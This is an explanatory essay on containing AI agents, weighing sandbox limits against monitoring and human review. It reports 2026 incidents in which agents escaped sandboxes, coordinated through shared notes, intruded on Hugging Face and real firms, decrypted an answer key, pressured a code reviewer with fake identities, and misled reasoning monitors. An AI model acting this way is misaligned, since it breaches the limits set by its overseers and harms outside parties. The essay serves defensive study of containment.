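Checking that a guarantee's conditions still hold becomes nearly the same task as checking each action when the relevant condition can change with every step. A coding agent's conditions include the text it has just read. If the guarantee holds only when none of that text is hostile, something has to read each new file or web page and judge whether it contains hidden instructions. This takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether the agent's next action is harmful, has to be done about as often, and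 misses problems in similar ways. Anthropic still favours inspecting the results of networked tools before the model reads them, even though this adds a delay.

An irreversible action has a similar effect. If the last chance to intervene safely is just before the agent sends an email, a monitor that tracks the agent's situation has to check the email.

Where the job allows it, restricting the agent's sources separates the tasks again, because a program can enforce the restriction without judging any text. If the job requires reading customers' emails, something has to judge each email as it arrives.

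## When a more capable agent outgrows its sandbox

Installing a better agent can cause a shift, just as changes in emails, weather or traffic can. An agent that can't finish its task the expected way looks for another, which may take it through a gap in its boundary, whereas fog thickens regardless of how well a car's cameras handle it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. One Claude model worked out which benchmark Anthropic was using to test it and decrypted the answer key.

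### Why searching matters

Suppose a boundary has a gap that one action in 100,000 would hit by chance. An agent that takes 40 actions in each of 100 jobs has about a 4% chance of hitting it. If the agent gets stuck on all 100 jobs and tries 5,000 different actions in each, the chance is over 99%. These figures treat the attempts as random, but a capable agent tries the promising ones first, so it is likely to find the gap sooner. Once one agent has found the gap, it may be able to tell others.

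A restriction is supposed to hold for every agent. A boundary without gaps does, but one with an undiscovered flaw holds only for agents that can't find the flaw. An operator may trust such a boundary because no agent has ever escaped it, but that record covers only the agents that have run there so far. It doesn't carry over to a new agent, just as the evidence behind a driverless car's operating domain doesn't carry over to a new driving system. The operator can therefore think they have a restriction when they have something closer to a characterisation of past agents.

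Several laboratories found this out in 2026, mostly while testing how well their models could break into computer systems. They had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full ability.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran its agents in containers, many of which had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that needed extra software could get it from an internal package service instead of public sites. OpenAI assumed that this service would only supply software. But the service had its own internet connection and flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and agents in separate containers could all write files to it.

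The trouble started on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet exercise during training that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on the service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

OpenAI noticed parts of this several times without recognizing the whole problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using the service to communicate, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

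The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, 54 days after agents first reached the internet and 11 days after they got out again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the search was closely tied to tasks the agents couldn't solve. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept. They kept going because they had read a public description of a stricter grader, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

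OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also began building more isolated sandboxes and changing its network so that a single compromised service can't open a path to the internet.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The tests asked Claude to break into the systems of fictional companies, in environments built by an outside partner. These environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Anthropic had assumed they were sealed, and had told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access.

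Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they accessed several hundred rows of real data from a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

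Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default and to verify this before every test. Prompts should also instruct the agent, for example with "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas the false claim may lead the agent to conclude that everything it reaches is part of the exercise.

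An earlier test had shown that a Claude model could get out of a working sandbox. Researchers put Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted environment and told it to try to escape. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), it reached the internet, sent one of the researchers a message and published details of what it had done. The researcher learned of the escape from the message, without having to search old records. Anthropic judged the model's blast radius too high for release in April 2026.

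Anthropic described a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

### The UK test with the internet switched on

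The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports unauthorised action in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside virtual machines. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, and it didn't anticipate that they would use the connection to target real people. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

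AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions. The breakdown by model is more informative than the total:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. The percentages therefore don't show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

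The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason each time it grants internet access. It is also adding narrower network controls and live monitoring.

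### The same gap, different agents

The incidents can't show how much depended on the agent, because the tasks and environments also differed. Tests that put several models in the same environment are better evidence, and Anthropic built some by recreating parts of its own and other companies' incidents. Some of the tasks can't be completed without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Of the models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

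*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's tests, in which the agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox and something outside would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they don't always use what they find there, and they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

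Training can also make such behaviour more likely. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. Afterwards, the model tended to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated outside systems. It had misbehaved less before the training.

One way to think about these results is to separate three probabilities. Let *g* be the chance that a boundary has a gap, *f* the chance that the agent finds it, and *u* the chance that the agent then uses it. The chance of an escape is

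*g* × *f* × *u*.

A more capable model usually has a higher *f*, and better training can lower *u*. In a weakened sandbox, testers have made sure there is a gap that isn't hard to find, so the results mostly reflect *u*. If the 80% and 30% from the rebuilt incident are also rough values of *u*, Mythos 5.1 would be more dangerous than Mythos 5 only if it were more than about 2.7 times as likely to find a real gap. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of *f*.

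The value of *u* is also uncertain because a model may suspect that it is being tested. If it behaves better as a result, it will look safer than it is. But suspicion could also make a model look less safe than it is. In the rebuilt incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so suspicion may have made them more willing to cause harm.

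An operator can also lower *u* without changing the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, reduced reaching outside by up to 96%. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT. These are large effects for little work, but a written rule, unlike a restriction, works only if the agent follows it, and somebody has to test that again with each new model.

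### Whether careful engineering is enough

Most of these failures began with somebody's mistake, which supports the case for careful engineering. Anthropic's partner left a connection open, and AISI granted more access than the task needed. Anthropic said in September that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. In Anthropic's products, mature isolation software held while the company's own additions failed. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests for escapes and found that models had used misconfigurations but hadn't broken the boundary of its own sandbox software. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because an earlier automated search of Anthropic's records missed an incident.

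Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the model's behavior as well as to configuration. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it withdrew that assessment in September because Mythos 5 had tended to explain away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This changes the explanation of the incidents more than the remedy, because a sealed environment would have stopped Mythos 5 whether or not it believed the systems were real.

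The argument against relying on a sandbox is that ordinary software has too many flaws for anyone to find them all before a capable agent does. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a researcher at the firm Trail of Bits who watched OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber succeed in a test of this kind. The researcher concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent because there is "simply too much attack surface". Even an ordinary feature such as a display adds flaws that an agent can exploit.

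OpenAI's case supports this view. The package service was another company's established product, so Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components wouldn't have ruled it out. On 9 July, two agents also took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one from reaching the internet directly, but it got out through the package service.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, finds evidence for each side of the dispute in OpenAI's account. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the one exit they had, which is hard to blame on carelessness. But OpenAI also took no action on the messages its staff saw in May, and when it rebuilt the service in July, it failed to patch a flaw that had been public for weeks. Green notes that outside investigators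 keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites, and that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a remote chatbot.

Another of Green's arguments applies however strong each sandbox is. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store, and that these changed what the recipients did. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead. Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. A piece of text takes over one agent, which then passes the text to others. If personal assistants share email and documents in the same way, a boundary around each assistant doesn't limit what happens to the group.

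The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Careful engineering would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, and it is probably still enough for an agent that isn't especially good at finding software flaws. For an agent that is, the OpenAI and Trail of Bits cases are good evidence that careful use of ordinary tools isn't enough. Anything the agent can send a request to becomes part of the boundary. A reference monitor must be small enough to analyse completely, and a full-featured package service is far too large for that.

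An operator can respond by removing services from the agent's environment. For example, the cloud version of Codex installs its libraries before the agent starts and then disconnects from the network, so the agent has no package service to attack. The software that confines the agent may still have flaws, but there is much less of it to check.

### Fewer connections or more monitoring

In October, Anthropic restricted its models' environment by switching off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the October report (2026). OpenAI relied more on oversight. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra models,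 the rule also covers all other research work with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

Disconnecting the tests directly addresses Anthropic's failure without anyone having to judge what an agent is trying to do. It would have helped OpenAI less, because OpenAI already intended many of its containers to be offline. Monitoring can catch an escape through a gap that nobody knew about. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That was probably a favourable test, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the system.

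Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but the test continued.

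Each company has also adopted some of the other's approach. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task, and OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly. Both are trying to give agents less reason to look for a way out. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every test has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

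Anthropic also wants partners to have each model try to escape the sandbox before its tests begin. The attempt should be offline, closely supervised and ideally inside a second sandbox. This provides evidence about the new agent rather than its predecessors. But a model that finds no way out in an hour of looking may find one after a day stuck on a task it can't solve. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

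## What tight limits cost, and which actions still need checking

Removing an agent's network connection gives it fewer ways to escape its limits, but legitimate tasks may need that connection. Before replacing checks with limits, an operator needs to know how much useful work the limits will prevent and which actions people will still have to check.

### Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with a tool they call Boundary-Bench. They gave 12 coding agents, each a model with its own scaffolding software, 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. The tasks included compiling software, repairing a code repository and setting up a web server. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels, and each level added limits to the one before:

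- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** the agent can also reach only 205 approved internet domains, and can write only to its working folders and a few others.

Linux enforces the limits on the agent and on every program it starts. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it discovers each one through an ordinary error message.

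Under the strict level, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%.

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strict | Rise in cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
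| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 41% |

Most of the average drop in task success came from removing administrator rights. The effect of network limits may be understated, because a task that already fails without administrator rights can't fail again for lack of a website. The approved list includes GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage, where an attacker can open an account, so even the strict level would do little to stop an agent from sending out data. Davidovich and colleagues measured how the limits affected task success, not how much security they provide, and a policy that closed those routes would presumably make more tasks fail.

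The strict level made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and one required a file that only Hugging Face supplies. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of the other 82 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits for the remaining 32. The seven impossible tasks account for about half of the average drop in success, since the success rate on the other 82 fell only from 72.5% to 65.1%.

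An operator can predict much of the remaining loss before running any agent, by replaying solutions to past jobs under the proposed policy and seeing which ones break. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked under the limits, success fell by two points, which could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell by almost 16 points and the average cost rose to 2.6 times what it had been.

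### How the agents reacted to refusals

On the 82 possible tasks, the agents seldom gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while runs that used up their time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and runs that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Davidovich and colleagues also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict level and read all 200 records. The agent succeeded as often as before on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code or finding substitute data.

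This persistence explains much of Grok 4.5's 167% rise in cost. According to the published totals, one attempt at each of the seven impossible tasks cost a total of about $1 at the open level and $48 at the strict level. The difference makes up 60% of the agent's extra spending. On the 82 possible tasks, its cost rose by 68%.

Agents also kept trying blocked addresses. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5, and about 62% of all network refusals came from retrying an address already blocked in the same run. Some of these may have been automatic retries by an installer. Errors that looked final, such as a read-only folder error, led to no repeat attempts.

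An agent that gets stuck often finishes the job by looking for another way, which is harmless inside a sound boundary. But limits that block necessary work may give the agent more reason to look for a gap in the boundary, so they may reduce safety as well as cost money. OpenAI's agents found their way onto the internet while stuck on tasks they couldn't solve, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that many agents turn to broader and more powerful tools after a tool fails.

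Refusals can also make results look better than they are. In 13 runs of the task that needed the Hugging Face file, agents could not access the file but still submitted the exact number the grader expected. Davidovich and colleagues think the models may have memorised the answer. The grader checked only for the number, so these runs passed.

### What three trials can show

Three attempts at a single task are weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds at it. An agent that succeeds half the time will pass all three or fail all three in a quarter of cases.

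The totals are more reliable because they combine 267 runs for each agent at each level. When an agent repeated the whole set of tasks, its success rate typically varied by one to three points. Grok 4.5's loss of 7.1 points and the 11-point gap between its loss and Claude Sonnet 5's are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between Sonnet 5's loss of 18.3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 18.0 is smaller than that variation. Davidovich and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these losses and present them as a spread rather than a ranking.

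More trials wouldn't show whether the losses carry over to other work, because the benchmark's tasks were written for an open container. Under the strict level, 39 of the 89 original solutions broke. A company whose jobs don't need administrator rights might lose much less. It could also tell its agents what the limits are, as Cursor does in its error messages.

Limits that fit the task also have fewer drawbacks. *SkillScope* (2026) tested this on agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. Deleting actions that a task didn't need made the skills much less useful. Blocking those actions by default, but allowing them when a task required them, kept all 249 test tasks working and reduced the number with excessive actions from 249 to 27. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent, the actions they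 wrongly refuse, delay and the burden on users.

### Pressure to widen the limits

When a limit stops a job, the quickest fix is usually to add an exception. Davidovich and colleagues could have made the seventh task possible by adding Hugging Face to the approved list, but they chose not to because they didn't want to fit the policy to the test. A team with a deadline might decide differently. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

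Allowing connections to Hugging Face would let the agent download the file, but could also let it upload data. It is safer for a person or a program outside the container to fetch the file and put it in the working folder. The agent then gets the data without a new connection, although the file could still contain hidden instructions.

If no exceptions are allowed during a job, the agent can reach only the approved addresses, whatever it does. If a reviewer can grant exceptions, the agent can also reach any other address it persuades the reviewer to approve, so the boundary's guarantee depends partly on the reviewer's error rate. If an agent asks for one harmful exception a day and the reviewer wrongly grants 1% of them, the chance of at least one wrong grant within 100 days is about 63%. Permanent exceptions also apply to every later job, and they can accumulate in the same way as permissions.

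An operator who has to grant an exception can limit it to one operation at one address, make it expire when the job ends, and check which earlier claims about the boundary still hold.

### A procedure for dividing the work

Official guidance favours combining limits with selective review. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, advises companies to limit risks first, then require approval at important checkpoints, because continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. According to TechInformed, joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies in the other Five Eyes countries calls for human approval of outgoing network traffic and actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. CyberScoop adds that system designers, rather than the agent, should decide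 which actions need approval.

An operator can turn this advice into five steps:

1. List the unacceptable outcomes, including harm from what the agent fails to do.
2. Block the outcomes that a rule can express, using a mechanism the agent can't change.
3. Let the agent take reversible actions inside the boundary without review.
4. Review irreversible actions, and anything that leaves the boundary, before they take effect. If there are too many to review, cap their number or value so that the worst total is tolerable.
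5. Check a sample of everything else afterwards.

The third step requires a strict test of what counts as reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can therefore undo a private edit but not a leak. Restoring a saved copy of even a private file can erase changes that somebody else made after the agent's edit, as happened in the paper's experiments.

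Reversibility ratings for tools are still unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and then one of them reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The review matched the draft for only 75 of these tools, and it put 67 of the other 73 in a less reversible class. An operator should test the undo procedure before relying on it.

Selective review can also require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary jobs under a policy that required approval for hard-to-reverse actions and for some outgoing requests after the agent had read data. The policy would have required about 1.6 approvals per job.

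The fifth step has to cover side effects as well as failed tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Meng, 2026) describes coding tasks altered to provoke unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing that damage. These rates don't apply to everyday work, but they show that a passing test is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong.

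### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day. The agent can pay refunds of up to $50 each and $5,000 a day in total. On a normal day, it pays 200 refunds averaging $15, refuses 80 claims and passes 20 claims above $50 to staff. The other 700 requests are questions.

CMSWire's *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails* lists refunds among the actions that often need stricter approval. But spending 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 daily requests would take a person 8 hours and 20 minutes.

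The shop starts by listing four unacceptable outcomes: a large loss of money, refusal of valid claims, disclosure of personal data, and misleading replies.

**Money.** The worst loss from refunds is $5,000 a day, or $10,000 if abuse takes two days to notice. This holds only if the payment system keeps the count and the agent has no other way to give money away, such as issuing vouchers. A refund is hard to reverse once the customer has the money, but the cap keeps the total loss tolerable, so nobody has to approve a $15 refund. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, in which only payments above a set amount need approval.

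The $10,000 figure assumes that somebody notices the abuse. Fraudsters who take $300 a day might blend in with ordinary claims and cost the shop $109,500 in a year. If each false claim were for $15, 20 of the day's 220 refunds would be false. Staff who checked ten random refunds a day would pick at least one false claim on about 61% of days, though they would still have to recognise it.

A cap on refunds does not prevent the agent from wrongly refusing them, and wrongful refusals make the shop's spending look better. Staff can usually reverse a refusal by contacting the customer and paying, so they can check all 80 refusals afterwards, which takes 40 minutes at 30 seconds each.

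The cap on refunds doesn't limit leaks of personal data, but restricting the agent's credentials can prevent most of them. If the credentials open only the signed-in customer's records, the agent can't reveal anyone else's address.

**Misleading replies.** The agent might promise a refund the shop doesn't owe, or wrongly tell customers they have no right to one. Every reply leaves the boundary, so under the fourth step the shop has to review each one or limit what the agent can send. The shop can use fixed wording for statements about refund rights, but it can't write every answer in advance.

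For the remaining replies, the shop has to accept some risk and check a sample. Checking 50 random replies takes 25 minutes a day. If 2% of all replies are misleading, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, by which time about 60 customers will have received one. A sample this small would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 replies. If such an error could cause serious harm, for example in advice about an injury, the agent should pass every message on that subject to a person. CMSWire's *The AI Permission Map Every CX Leader Needs Before Scaling Support* also recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for the outcome after the agent acts.

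If staff spend three minutes on each of the 20 large claims, they work 2 hours and 10 minutes a day in total, about a quarter of the time needed to check every request. They spend most of that time on the large claims and the refusals, where a person's judgement is most likely to change the result.

### When a recall breaks the refund limits

Suppose the shop recalls a faulty product and valid refunds rise tenfold, to 2,000 a day worth $30,000. The agent reaches its $5,000 cap after about 333 refunds, which leaves 1,667 customers unpaid on the first day. The cap is working as designed, but it causes one of the outcomes the shop wanted to avoid. A fraudster could also leave customers unpaid on an ordinary day by using up the cap in the morning.

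Raising the cap to $30,000 would let the agent pay everyone. But it would also raise the worst loss to $60,000 over two days and make false claims worth a few thousand dollars a day much harder to spot.

A narrower exception would work better. The payment system could allow one refund for each recorded purchase of the faulty product, at the price paid and to the original card, for the next 30 days. If the shop sold 3,000 units at $15, these refunds couldn't exceed $45,000, and the money would go to people who bought the product. The $5,000 cap would still apply to all other refunds. The shop could also set an alert at $4,000, so staff have time to find out why claims are rising before the cap stops payments.

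### A coding agent and a robotaxi

For the coding agent that repairs the invoicing program, limits can replace almost all checking during the job. Its edits inside the offline container are reversible, so the third step lets them run, and the fourth step requires a review of only the patch. Similarly, GitHub's coding agent can add changes to a dedicated branch of a project but can't send them directly to the main branch, according to Salerno and colleagues.

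The developer should check the patch for unrelated changes as well as wrong totals. The container should also hold only the project that needs repair. One developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. If the agent has to work on a live database instead of a copy, its actions may be irreversible, so the developer has to review them before they run.

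Limits on a robotaxi can replace checks for only some harms. A ban on freeways keeps the car out of closed freeway lanes, but it doesn't protect pedestrians on the streets the car still uses, and nobody can undo a collision. Applied literally, the fourth step would require a person to review every manoeuvre, but at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in the second that even a very quick reviewer might need.

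The operator therefore has to rely mainly on evidence of how well the car drives in its domain. Checking recorded rides afterwards can reveal that a car entered a closed lane without hitting anyone, but it comes too late to protect the road crew during that ride.
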